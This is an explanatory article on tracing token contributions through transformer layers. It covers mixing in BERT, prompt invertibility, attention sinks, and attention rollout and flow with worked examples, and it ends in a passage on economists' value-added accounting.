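# Tracing Token Contributions Through the Layers of a Transformer

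## What happens to a token's information as it passes through a transformer?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text and makes predictions from it, most often about which word comes next. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017, and almost every large language model since then uses some version of it. Token attribution is the attempt to work out how much each piece of the input contributed to something the network computed. Someone who asks a model to summarise a contract might want to know which clause led to a particular sentence of the summary. An engineer might want to find the phrase in a prompt that caused a model to misbehave.

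Each layer of a transformer blends information from different places in the text, so by the end each internal vector is a mixture of many words. This makes a word's contribution harder to trace than if its information had stayed separate, and it isn't obvious that "how much did this word contribute?" still has a definite answer.

### The parts of a transformer

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and combines it with information about the token's position in the sequence. A vector is a list of numbers, 768 of them in a small model such as BERT-Base. Each layer then outputs exactly one vector per position, called a hidden state.

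Each layer computes an update from the hidden state and adds the result to it, so each position carries a running sum of the original embedding and the output of every attention head and MLP so far. This running sum is called the residual stream.

Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. Each layer has several heads working side by side (32 per layer in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, so 1,024 in all). A head multiplies the hidden state at every position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at each source position $j$, and passes the scores through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. Then it averages the value vectors with those weights:

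$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_w \exp(q_i \cdot k_w/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query vector and the $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention weights. Suppose the scores for three source positions are 2, 1 and 0. Exponentiating gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head's output is about (0.76, 0.33). Another matrix projects this output to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

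The 0.67 is a weight on a position, and that position holds just its own token's information only in the first layer. In layer 20, it holds whatever mixture of information from tokens has built up there.

The MLP is a small nonlinear network that works on one position at a time. It can't bring in anything from other positions, but it can transform the mixture it receives in ways that depend on what else is in it. Normalisation steps rescale each vector to a standard size, which means dividing by a number that depends on the whole vector. (BERT normalises the running sum itself; most newer models normalise only the copy that goes into each component.)

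Transformers come in two main varieties. In an encoder such as BERT, every position can draw on every other. In a decoder, the variety behind chatbots, a causal mask blocks attention to later positions, so position 5 can draw on tokens 1 to 5 and nothing else. The model computes its next-token prediction from the last position, the only one with access to the whole prompt. The mask also tilts the playing field towards early tokens, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues by treating the mask as a graph. In a four-layer decoder with three tokens, the first token has ten different routes to the last position, the second has four and the third has one. (A count of routes is not a measure of influence, since a route with tiny attention weights carries next to nothing.)

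### Three questions that sound like one

People who ask where a token's information went may be asking any of three things.

1. What does a hidden state hold? That is, which tokens could somebody recover from it? Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict the token from the vector.
2. What contributed to it? This asks for shares. Some accounting rule divides up the computation that took place and assigns a portion to each token.
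3. What would change if the token were gone? Here the researcher deletes or replaces the token, runs the model again and compares. The difference is the removal effect.

A toy example shows how a token's recoverability, its share of the hidden state and its effect on the answer can differ. Suppose token A can affect only the first coordinate of a hidden state, token B can affect only the second, and the state is (0.9, 0.1). The model answers "yes" whenever the second coordinate exceeds 0.05. Both tokens can be recovered perfectly, and a rule that assigns credit by size gives A 90% and B 10%. However, the answer changes if B is deleted but not if A is. All three findings are correct, but reporting one as though it were another will mislead people.

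### How strongly BERT mixes its tokens

The classic measurements for the first two questions come from *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019). Both were made on the same BERT model and the same text, 408 examples from a collection of sentence pairs, averaging 58 tokens each.

For contribution they devised a method called Hidden Token Attribution. Take the hidden state $e_j^l$ at position $j$ after layer $l$, and ask how much it would move if somebody nudged the embedding $x_i$ of input token $i$ by a tiny amount. The gradient answers this. The method takes the size of that gradient for every input token and divides by the total, so that the shares sum to 1:

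$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert_2}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert_2}$$

A token's contribution to the hidden state at its own position, $c_{j,j}^l$, had a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. Most of the decline therefore came early. In the first three layers, a position's own token was always the largest contributor. Another token contributed more at 18% of positions by layer 6, and at 30% in the last two layers.

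The typical token still contributed 10.7% of the information at its own position, roughly six times the 1.7% or so that an even split among 58 tokens would give. The rest came mostly from close neighbours, though the share from distant tokens grew in the later layers.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact percentages. A gradient measures the response to very small changes, and a token can matter a great deal even when that response is close to zero, like a switch that is already fully on. Taking only the gradient's size also discards its direction, so two tokens that push a hidden state in opposite directions both get positive credit. In effect, the method answers a small-scale version of the third question and converts the result into shares for the second. This is one of several legitimate ways to assign credit.

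Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map at each layer to recover each token's input embedding from its hidden state. They then checked whether the map's output was closer to that token's embedding than to any other in the sentence. The last layer's map correctly identified 93% of tokens in sentences held out from training.

At the last layer, the typical token accounts for about a tenth of its own hidden state, but a simple map can still identify it 93% of the time. Another token contributes more at 30% of positions, and the map fails at only 7%, so at around 23% of positions the token is identifiable even though another token contributes more.

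A token can make up a small share of a hidden state and still be identifiable, as long as that share is distinctive. For example, a hidden state might have four coordinates, where the first two store the position's own token and the other two store context. If the state is (0.1, 0, 0, 0.9), context makes up nine tenths of it, but a linear map that keeps only the first two coordinates recovers the token without error. With 768 coordinates, a model has plenty of room for this sort of separation. The test was also fairly easy, because the map only had to pick the right token out of the few dozen in the same sentence. Its target embeddings also included position information, which might have helped (though Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3).

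The form in which BERT stores a token's identity changes across layers. A map fitted to layer 1 fell below 70% accuracy when Brunner and colleagues applied it to layers 11 and 12. They wrote that the relation between mixing and identifiability remained an open question.

### Does a hidden state determine the whole prompt?

The 93% figure for BERT concerns one token per position. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a much stronger result for decoders. The final hidden state at the last position almost surely identifies the entire prompt, meaning that no two different prompts produce exactly the same vector.

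The proof uses the squared distance between the final hidden states of two different prompts, treated as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic (roughly, very smooth) because every part of a standard transformer is. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. This one isn't zero everywhere, since it is easy to construct parameters that separate the two prompts. A random initialisation therefore has probability zero of giving both prompts the same final hidden state. The result still holds after training, because gradient descent can't move a spread-out distribution of parameter values onto a set of zero volume in a finite number of steps.

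The theorem does not hold if two vocabulary items have identical embeddings, because prompts that differ only in those items will collide. The proof also doesn't cover models whose weights have been rounded to a few bits. In practice, collisions don't seem to occur. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on each model and found none, and they found none in 4-bit versions of several models either. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair in the final layer was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth.

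Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers the prompt, and it reconstructed 100 out of 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search procedure to recover 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly, and found that the failures were mostly common function words whose embeddings are close together. Both methods have the advantage of using the hidden states at *every* position. They work from left to right, so at each step they already have the earlier tokens and need to find only one more. According to the theorem, a whole prompt can in principle be recovered from the last vector alone, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method for this to future work.

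The theorem doesn't help with attribution. If the last hidden state determines the prompt, then it contains complete information about every token, whether that token is the decisive word in a question or a stray comma. Measuring how much of each token's information the hidden state retains would therefore give 100% for every token, so we can't use this measure to compare their contributions.

### Token identity and perturbations in newer models

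A vector can contain information that is hard to extract. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify the input token from the hidden state at its own position in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. The probes chose from the entire vocabulary, which is a harder test than the one used on BERT. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest point around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and dropped again near the end.

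In a causal decoder, the positions before a token have no access to it, so later layers at the token's position can't retrieve it from them unless the token repeats an earlier word or the earlier text makes it predictable. If a probe's ability to identify the token partly recovers in the later layers, the hidden state must have carried the token through the middle layers in a form the probe couldn't use.

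A plausible cause of the drop near the end is that a decoder's last layers have to convert a description of the text so far into a prediction of what comes next. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) measured this drop in an ordinary 12-layer transformer. A probe for the previous token had a loss of 2.16 at layer 10 and 3.98 at layer 12 (higher is worse), so most of the drop happened within two layers.

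*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) is a post-mortem of an attempt to use attention maps to study how language models represent relations such as the one between "Labradoodle" and "dog". They report that by mid-depth, the cosine similarity between a token's hidden state and its original embedding had dropped substantially, and they take this to mean that later hidden states no longer correspond to tokens. That seems too strong, because a hidden state can become less similar to the original embedding and still identify the token. In BERT, direct similarity to the original embedding also declined from about layer 4, but a trained linear map could still identify 93% of the tokens at the final layer.

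Their second finding is more damaging to common practice. They shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the resulting attention maps still looked linguistically structured. They give no figures for this and judged the maps by eye, but that is also how people generally use them. A head that mostly attends to the preceding position produces a diagonal whatever the words are, and a reader who has the sentence in mind will find relations along it. So a sensible-looking map is weak evidence that the model related those words to each other.

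Another way to observe mixing is to change one token and follow the effect through the layers. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) replaced a token with its closest neighbour in the vocabulary, using a version of BERT that classifies film reviews. Across 500 reviews, the gap between the original and altered hidden states widened with depth, except in the last layer. They also tracked individual words. In one review, the vocabulary item closest to the hidden state for "ashamed" was still "ashamed" after nine layers. After ten, it was the marker BERT uses to separate sentences, and after twelve, the items ranked just below the closest were "2005", "courses", "1985" and "productive".

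In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) computed the exact derivatives of each component in a trained language model. They found that attention and the MLPs enlarge small disturbances, while normalisation and the residual connections limit them. A token's effect on the final state therefore depends on the balance between these components.

The apparent size of a removal effect also depends on how it is measured, so any quoted figure needs to name the measure. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted text for GPT-2 in several ways. Replacing 30% of tokens at random and replacing 30% of whole words changed the model's generated text by almost the same amount (0.58 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the model's average loss on the text, which was 3.9 for clean input, rose to 8.6 with token replacement and only 7.4 with word replacement.

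The effects of separate removals don't reliably add up to their combined effect either. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examined words that span several tokens, where information about the first token partly reaches the last position through the positions in between. The experiment corrupted what those middle positions had picked up through attention and measured how well the last position still represented the word. Corrupting all of them at once lowered the score by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. In the five-token case, the combined drop was 1.6 times the sum of the individual drops. When one position is corrupted, the others partly compensate, so testing them one at a time underestimates their combined importance.

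### Attention sinks as a brake on mixing

In a simplified transformer, repeated averaging makes the hidden states converge. If two positions each keep 75% of their own vector and take 25% of the other's at every layer, the difference between them halves each time, and after 12 layers it is 1/4096 of what it was. Residual connections and MLPs slow this convergence in real models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that trained models have also learned to limit it by using attention sinks.

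An attention sink is a position that receives a lot of attention but passes on very little information. It is usually the first position, where many models place a marker for the beginning of the text. Sinks may be useful because the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so the head has no direct way to add nothing to the residual stream. But it can add almost nothing by putting 95% of its weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero. Barbero and colleagues show a head in Google's Gemma 7B that behaves like this. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start marker, whose value vector is the smallest in the example they plot.

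If sinks limit mixing, models that would otherwise mix more should have more sinks, and Barbero and colleagues found this pattern. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave the first position more than 0.8 of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. Small models that they trained themselves had almost no sinks when the training texts were 128 tokens long, and many more when the texts were longer.

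In their most direct test, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B ("greatest" to "best", for example) and found that the disturbance spread much further when they had removed the start marker. This is less convincing than it first appears, because a model that has always had a start marker may break without one, and that could account for some of the extra spread. When they removed the marker from one of their own small models, which had been trained with it always in first place, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

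In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) use a cleaner intervention to trace sinks to massive activations, which are very large values in the start marker's hidden state that can make it a thousand or more times larger than usual. In Llama 3 8B, they left the marker in place and deleted only what the first layer's MLP adds to it. The massive activations never formed, and the sinks disappeared at every depth. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that these activations emerge within one layer.

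Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose a rough timetable from this. Models mix broadly in about the first fifth of their layers, mix little from there to about 85% of the way up while the sinks are active, and then make local refinements. BERT shows a similar pattern, with most of the drop in a token's own share coming at the start, although BERT is an encoder and the measure is different. The middle stage also overlaps with the layers where Rizwan and colleagues had the most trouble recovering token identity. The causes may differ, however, since Rizwan and colleagues saw a similar dip in a full-attention model whose hidden states showed no such compression.

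*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) links sinks to poor retrieval from the middle of long texts, and several groups have designed attention mechanisms with gates that reduce the need for them. Sinks also make attention weight a misleading measure of a token's contribution. In a causal decoder, the first position can attend only to itself, so the start marker has the same hidden state at a given layer for every prompt. More than three quarters of the heads in the largest Llama 3.1 model give it most of their attention, so treating attention weight as contribution assigns much of the credit to a token that carries no information about the prompt.

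## How do attention rollout and attention flow trace tokens back to the input?

A transformer's attention weights link each position to positions in the layer below. Attention rollout and attention flow turn these weights into scores that link a late hidden state to the input tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced both methods. Both are easy to apply because they need only the attention weights from one run of the model.

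The conversion is necessary because, in later layers, each position holds a mixture of information from several tokens. Suppose that in layer 2, a head at the last position puts half its attention on position 2. If 30% of position 2's content came from token 1 in layer 1, then some of that attention should be attributed to token 1, but a heatmap of layer 2 shows all of it under token 2. In the six-layer model that Abnar and Zuidema trained, the attention weights above layer 3 were also close to uniform, so heatmaps of those layers barely distinguished between positions.

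### One matrix per layer

Both methods start by reducing each layer to a single matrix. They average the attention weights over all heads, which gives a matrix $W$ whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average weight that position $i$ puts on position $j$. The matrix also has to account for the residual connection. If $V_l$ stands for the contents of all positions after layer $l$, and attention simply adds a weighted average, then

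$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W V_l = (W + I)\,V_l$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each row of $W + I$ sums to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve it and get $A = 0.5W + 0.5I$.

Averaging attention weights over heads treats all heads as equally important. If one head puts 0.9 of its weight on the subject of a sentence and another puts 0.9 on an attention sink, the average gives the two positions roughly equal credit. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe averages over heads as unreliable for attribution. Their method learns how much weight to give each head from experiments that remove parts of the text, and it performs about as well as methods that need many removals for each new text. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) applies rollout to models that process both video and text, and gives more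 weight to heads that attend strongly to the visual tokens.

The factor of one half gives attention and the position's existing content equal weight in every layer. This equal weighting comes from the formula rather than from measurement, and it makes a big difference in deep models. Treating attention weights as amounts of information also leaves out the value vectors (which later methods include), the MLPs and normalisation.

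### Rollout

In rollout, each entry of $A$ is a proportion. If position 3 takes 25% of its content from position 2, and position 2 took 30% of its content from token 1, then 7.5% of position 3 came from token 1 by that path. So the rule is to multiply the weights along a path and add up the results over all paths. Matrix multiplication does exactly this, and the rollout scores for a model with $L$ layers are the entries of

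$$\tilde{A} = A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Here is a constructed example with two layers, three tokens and a causal mask. The residual connection is already included.

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.15 & 0.25 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three paths lead from the last position at the top back to token 1. The path through position 1 has weight 0.15 × 1 = 0.15, the path through position 2 has 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, and the path through position 3 has 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. These weights add up to 0.285, which is token 1's score. Token 2 gets 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.355, and token 3 gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The three scores sum to 1, so they can serve as shares of the total.

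The raw attention weights behind the last row of $A_2$ are (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), so token 3 would rank last in a heatmap of layer 2. Rollout narrowly ranks it first because the residual connection carries most of the last position's own content straight up through the layers.

Rollout can also be seen as a random walk. The walk starts at the last position in the top layer and moves down one layer at a time, with the current row of $A$ giving the probabilities for the next position. A token's rollout score is the probability that the walk ends at that token.

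### Flow

Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe. A token's score is the most fluid that can run between it and the chosen hidden state if no pipe exceeds its capacity and everything that enters a position in between also leaves it. This is the maximum flow problem from graph theory, which standard algorithms solve.

A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the three paths to token 1 can carry min(0.15, 1) = 0.15, min(0.25, 0.3) = 0.25 and min(0.6, 0.1) = 0.1. With just two layers no two of these paths share a pipe, so we can add them up and get 0.50. Token 2 gets 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55, and token 3 gets 0.60. (With more layers, paths do share pipes, and adding up their separate capacities would overfill some of them.)

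These scores sum to 1.65 because the calculation for each token starts from an empty network, so the same pipe of capacity 0.6 at the top counts towards all three tokens. Flow scores therefore aren't shares of a total, though people can rescale them to sum to 1.

A token's flow score is never lower than its rollout score. The amounts that rollout sends along the paths to a token never exceed the connections' capacities, so they make up one possible flow, and the maximum flow must be at least as large. Rollout requires everything that leaves a position to carry the same mixture of tokens, whereas flow lets the position send on whichever part of the mixture raises the traced token's score. Flow therefore measures how much of the token could have got through. Abnar and Zuidema similarly describe rollout as the stricter method.

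Flow also takes more computation than rollout. "Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" estimates that computation grows with the square of the number of tokens for rollout and with the fourth power for flow, so doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

### The original tests

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small encoder with 6 layers and 8 heads to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. This task is convenient because it is clear which word should matter. After "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". The model was right 96% of the time.

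"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" measures each token's importance by replacing it with a placeholder for unknown words and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The paper calls this removal effect blank-out. It computes the rank correlation between these scores and the attention scores of the position that the classifier reads from, over 2,000 test sentences. A correlation of 1 means the two methods rank the tokens identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

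| Correlation with blank-out | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, attention rollout and attention flow both do far better than raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer, where each position still holds only its own token, scores 0.69, which is about as good as the two methods do on this task.

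The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 in the first column is also odd. In layer 1, rollout differs from raw attention only by the residual term, which, for a single row, raises the position's own score and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. The drop would therefore have to come from one special token moving up the ranking. With sentences this short, how a single token is treated can change the correlation a lot.

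Abnar and Zuidema repeated the comparison with input gradients in place of blank-out. The last-layer correlations were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. They then compared the methods with input gradients on 100 samples from a pretrained model, a version of DistilBERT that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The correlations were about 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. The methods ranked in the same order, but all three correlated only weakly with the gradients, so the strong results come from one small model trained on one grammatical task.

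### Generalized Attention Flow

*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) keeps the network used in attention flow but changes the capacities of its connections. An attention weight measures how much one position reads from another, but not whether that reading affected the output. The paper's best version therefore multiplies each attention weight by its gradient (how much the model's output would change if that weight rose slightly), sets negative products to zero, and averages over heads. A connection gets a large capacity only if the model uses it heavily and it supports the output. Setting negative products to zero removes connections that push against the output. The formulas also drop the identity term that represented the residual connection.

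They also solve for all tokens at once. One source feeds every position at the top, one drain collects from every input token, and a token's score is the amount that passes through it. This makes the scores add up to the total flow, but the division among tokens is no longer unique. In the three-token example, if the last position is the only source, the total can't exceed 1, because the pipes leaving that position add up to 1. Sending (0.40, 0, 0.60) to the three tokens reaches this maximum, and so does sending (0.15, 0.55, 0.30). Token 2 gets nothing in one solution and more than half in the other. (Abnar and Zuidema's version avoids this, since it computes a separate maximum for each token, and the size of a maximum is unique even when the route isn't. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht use the non-uniqueness to dispute an earlier claim that attention flows are Shapley values, a fair-division rule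 from game theory.)

Their remedy is the barrier method from optimisation. They minimise

$$-F - \mu \sum_e \big[\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\big]$$

where $F$ is the total flow, $f_e$ is the flow in pipe $e$, $u_e$ is its capacity and $\mu$ is a small positive number. The penalty grows without limit as any pipe gets close to empty or full, and its shape guarantees exactly one best solution. As $\mu$ shrinks, the total approaches the true maximum. The penalty is what makes the answer unique, though. Nothing in the model favours this division over the others, and a different penalty could select a different one.

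Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested the method on BERT classifiers for five datasets. They masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, then 20% and so on up to 90%, and averaged the drop in the probability of the model's original prediction. A larger drop means the method found tokens that mattered more.

| Average drop in probability | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
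| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow with attention weights | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Flow with attention × gradient | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.434 | 0.396 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, the opposite of what Abnar and Zuidema found on their agreement task. Flow with plain attention weights as capacities beat raw attention on four. Adding gradients to the capacities improved flow on every dataset, so the gradients seem to account for much of the method's success.

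The margin over the best competitor is large on IMDB and tiny on Amazon and AG News. On Yelp, two older methods did better. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suggest that slang and typing errors in the reviews caused this, but they didn't test it. The ranking also depends on the measure. On Amazon, masking lowered the classifier's accuracy more with a gradient-based method called AttCAT (to 0.62) than with Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's method (to 0.67). On one short sentence, rollout took 0.15 seconds and all the flow variants took about 2.3.

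### What depth does to the scores

Rollout multiplies averaging matrices, so the more layers it covers, the less its scores depend on which position we ask about. In the earlier example of two positions that swap a quarter of their content in every layer, each position's rollout scores after 12 layers are almost exactly 0.5 for itself and 0.5 for the other.

Mixing in BERT doesn't seem to go this far. By Brunner and colleagues' gradient measure, the typical token's share of its own position after the last layer was still about six times an even split, whereas 12 layers of rollout with uniform attention would bring it down to almost exactly an even split. (BERT's attention isn't uniform, so this is only a rough comparison.)

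Under a causal mask, the product forgets in a particular direction. The random walk can only stay where it is or move towards the start of the text, and once it reaches position 1 it can never leave. With enough layers it almost always ends there. The three-token example shows how quickly this happens if we stack the same pair of layers again and again:

| Layers | Rollout for tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Flow for tokens 1, 2 and 3 |
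|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.285, 0.355, 0.360 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.556, 0.314, 0.130 | 1.00, 0.85, 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.957, 0.040, 0.002 | 1.00, 0.85, 0.60 |

The attention patterns are the same in every row, but two more layers reverse the ranking under both methods.

When attention is uniform, there is an exact formula. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the score of token $j$ at position $i$ after $H$ layers, where $\alpha$ is the share that attention contributes in each layer. It simplifies to

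$$\binom{i-1}{j-1}\sum_{m=j}^{i}(-1)^{m-j}\binom{i-j}{m-j}\left(1-\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{m}\right)^{H}$$

For a position's own token, only one term remains, $(1 - \alpha + \alpha/i)^H$. With the usual $\alpha = 0.5$, position 2 keeps 0.75 of its own token per layer, which leaves $0.75^{12}$, or about 3%, after 12 layers. At position 3, the first token has 94% after 12 layers and the position's own token has less than 1%.

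Attention is roughly uniform before training, when queries and keys are still random. Chowdhury measured how strongly each input position affects the last hidden state in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, and the ranking of positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking predicted by the theory.

Learned attention patterns don't prevent the drift. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that in a causal model made only of attention layers, the product of attention matrices converges on the first token exponentially fast if the model's weights stay bounded. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every layer moves some mass towards the start. Limiting each position to a window of recent tokens slows this but doesn't stop it.

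Attention sinks make the rollout score concentrate on the first position faster. Based on the sink-head count given earlier for the largest Llama 3.1 model, the head-averaged weight on that position is at least 0.78 × 0.8 = 0.62. Half of this, 0.31, goes into $A$. If every layer were like that, all other tokens combined would receive only about 1% of the rollout score after 12 layers, and the model has many more layers than that.

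### Measuring the residual share

Real models don't depend on their first token to this extent, and the factor of one half seems to be a large part of the error. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replace it with a measured share for each layer:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert X_{\text{new}} \rVert + \lVert \text{Attn} \rVert - \lVert X_{\text{old}} \rVert}{2\,\lVert X_{\text{new}} \rVert}$$

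$X_{\text{old}}$ is the residual stream before the attention update, $\text{Attn}$ is the update, and $X_{\text{new}}$ is their sum. Suppose the stream has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 1 at a right angle to it. The sum has length 10.05, and $\lambda$ is about 0.05 instead of the standard 0.5. With uniform attention, position 2 would keep about 73% of its own token after 12 layers, compared with 3% under the standard recipe.

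They compared three versions of rollout on ten decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters. One version left out the residual connection, one used the standard correction of a fixed half, and one used the measured shares. Each version's profile was compared with the model's sensitivity to each input position, which they computed from gradients and averaged over many prompts of 256 tokens. The distance between two profiles is how far the influence would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the prompt's length. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, this distance averaged 0.09 with the measured shares and 0.60 with the fixed half, which was hardly better than the 0.62 without the residual connection.

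A gradient can miss large effects, so Herasimchyk and colleagues repeated the comparison with blank-out on one of the datasets and found distances of 0.64, 0.63 and 0.10. With 2,048 tokens, the fixed half came close to the measured shares in three of the ten models, but its distance was still 0.45 or more in the other seven.

These profiles are averages over a collection of texts, and in some of the models Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the part of the attention weights that depends on the words. Their results show that the measured version puts about the right amount of influence at the beginning, middle and end of a prompt, but not that it finds the right word in a particular prompt.

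Measured shares don't rule out the drift either. Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that, under conditions similar to those of Wu and colleagues, any fixed positive share still makes the score collapse onto the first token as depth goes to infinity. Later tokens keep some of the score only if the shares shrink fast enough that their sum over all layers is finite. In a real model with finitely many layers, the drift depends on the total amount of mixing, which can be small even if the model is deep.

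### Position and content in decoders

Abnar and Zuidema ran all their tests on encoders and warned that both methods would favour early tokens in a decoder. They advised first normalising for how much of the text each position can attend to.

*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) tested both methods without this step on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. In 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest. Rollout also tended to score earlier tokens higher, and its scores had rank correlations of −0.54 to −0.91 with a token's closeness to the answer.

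The table of stacked layers helps explain the flow result. Flow from a token can enter the last position only through pipes from that token's position or later ones, because nothing can move backwards through the text. The combined capacity of these pipes limits the flow to 0.6 for token 3, 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85 for token 2, and 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.6 = 1 for token 1. From four layers on, the routes below can fill these pipes completely, so the flow scores equal the limits. Each earlier token can use one more pipe than the next, so the ranking has to follow position regardless of the text's content. Jin and colleagues found that flow equalled this limit exactly in one of their Qwen3 models.

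The number of routes from a token to the answer position grows very quickly with the distance between them. A 28-layer decoder has 28 routes from the token just before the answer position and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back. Rollout adds up all of them, however weak they are. Jin and colleagues mention that Metzger and colleagues have since normalised attention flow in decoders to remove the effect of position.

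Their own method scores each token by its single best route. A route's length is the sum of 1/weight over its steps, so one small weight makes the whole route long. In the two-layer example, the shortest route to token 1 goes through position 2 and has length 1/0.25 + 1/0.3 = 7.3, while the route to token 3 has length 1/0.6 + 1/0.6 = 3.3.

To test this, Jin and colleagues replaced tokens one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the answer changed. Their scores had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 with these changes. That left little room for improvement, since the changes from two different random replacements of the same token had correlations of only 0.59 to 0.71. The correlations for rollout and flow were at least 0.23 lower than those for Jin and colleagues' scores in every comparison.

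The tasks probably favoured the new method, because the models mostly had to look up a record or copy a word from a passage. In at least 94% of prompts, the best route from the token holding the answer went to the last position in a single jump. Tasks whose answers depend on many words at once would be a harder test for a score that keeps only one route.

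## How do economists trace value added through many stages of production?

Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path back to the input and adds up the results. Decades before transformers existed, economists used much the same calculation to work out how much each country or industry contributed to the price of a finished product. They faced a similar difficulty. Each stage of production uses the output of earlier stages, so a factory's product already contains many other producers' work.

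What they trace is value added, which is the price of a producer's output minus the cost of the inputs it bought. (It has nothing to do with the value vectors in an attention head.)

### Double counting

Los and Timmer (2018), in *Measuring Bilateral Exports of Value Added*, use a chain of four producing countries. Country Z makes a part from scratch and sells it to R for 1. R works on it and sells the result to S for 2, S sells to T for 3, and T finishes the product and sells it to consumers in country U for 4. Each country adds 1. Trade statistics record exports of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10, although the product is worth only 4. Z's contribution appears in all four export figures, R's in three, S's in two and T's in one.

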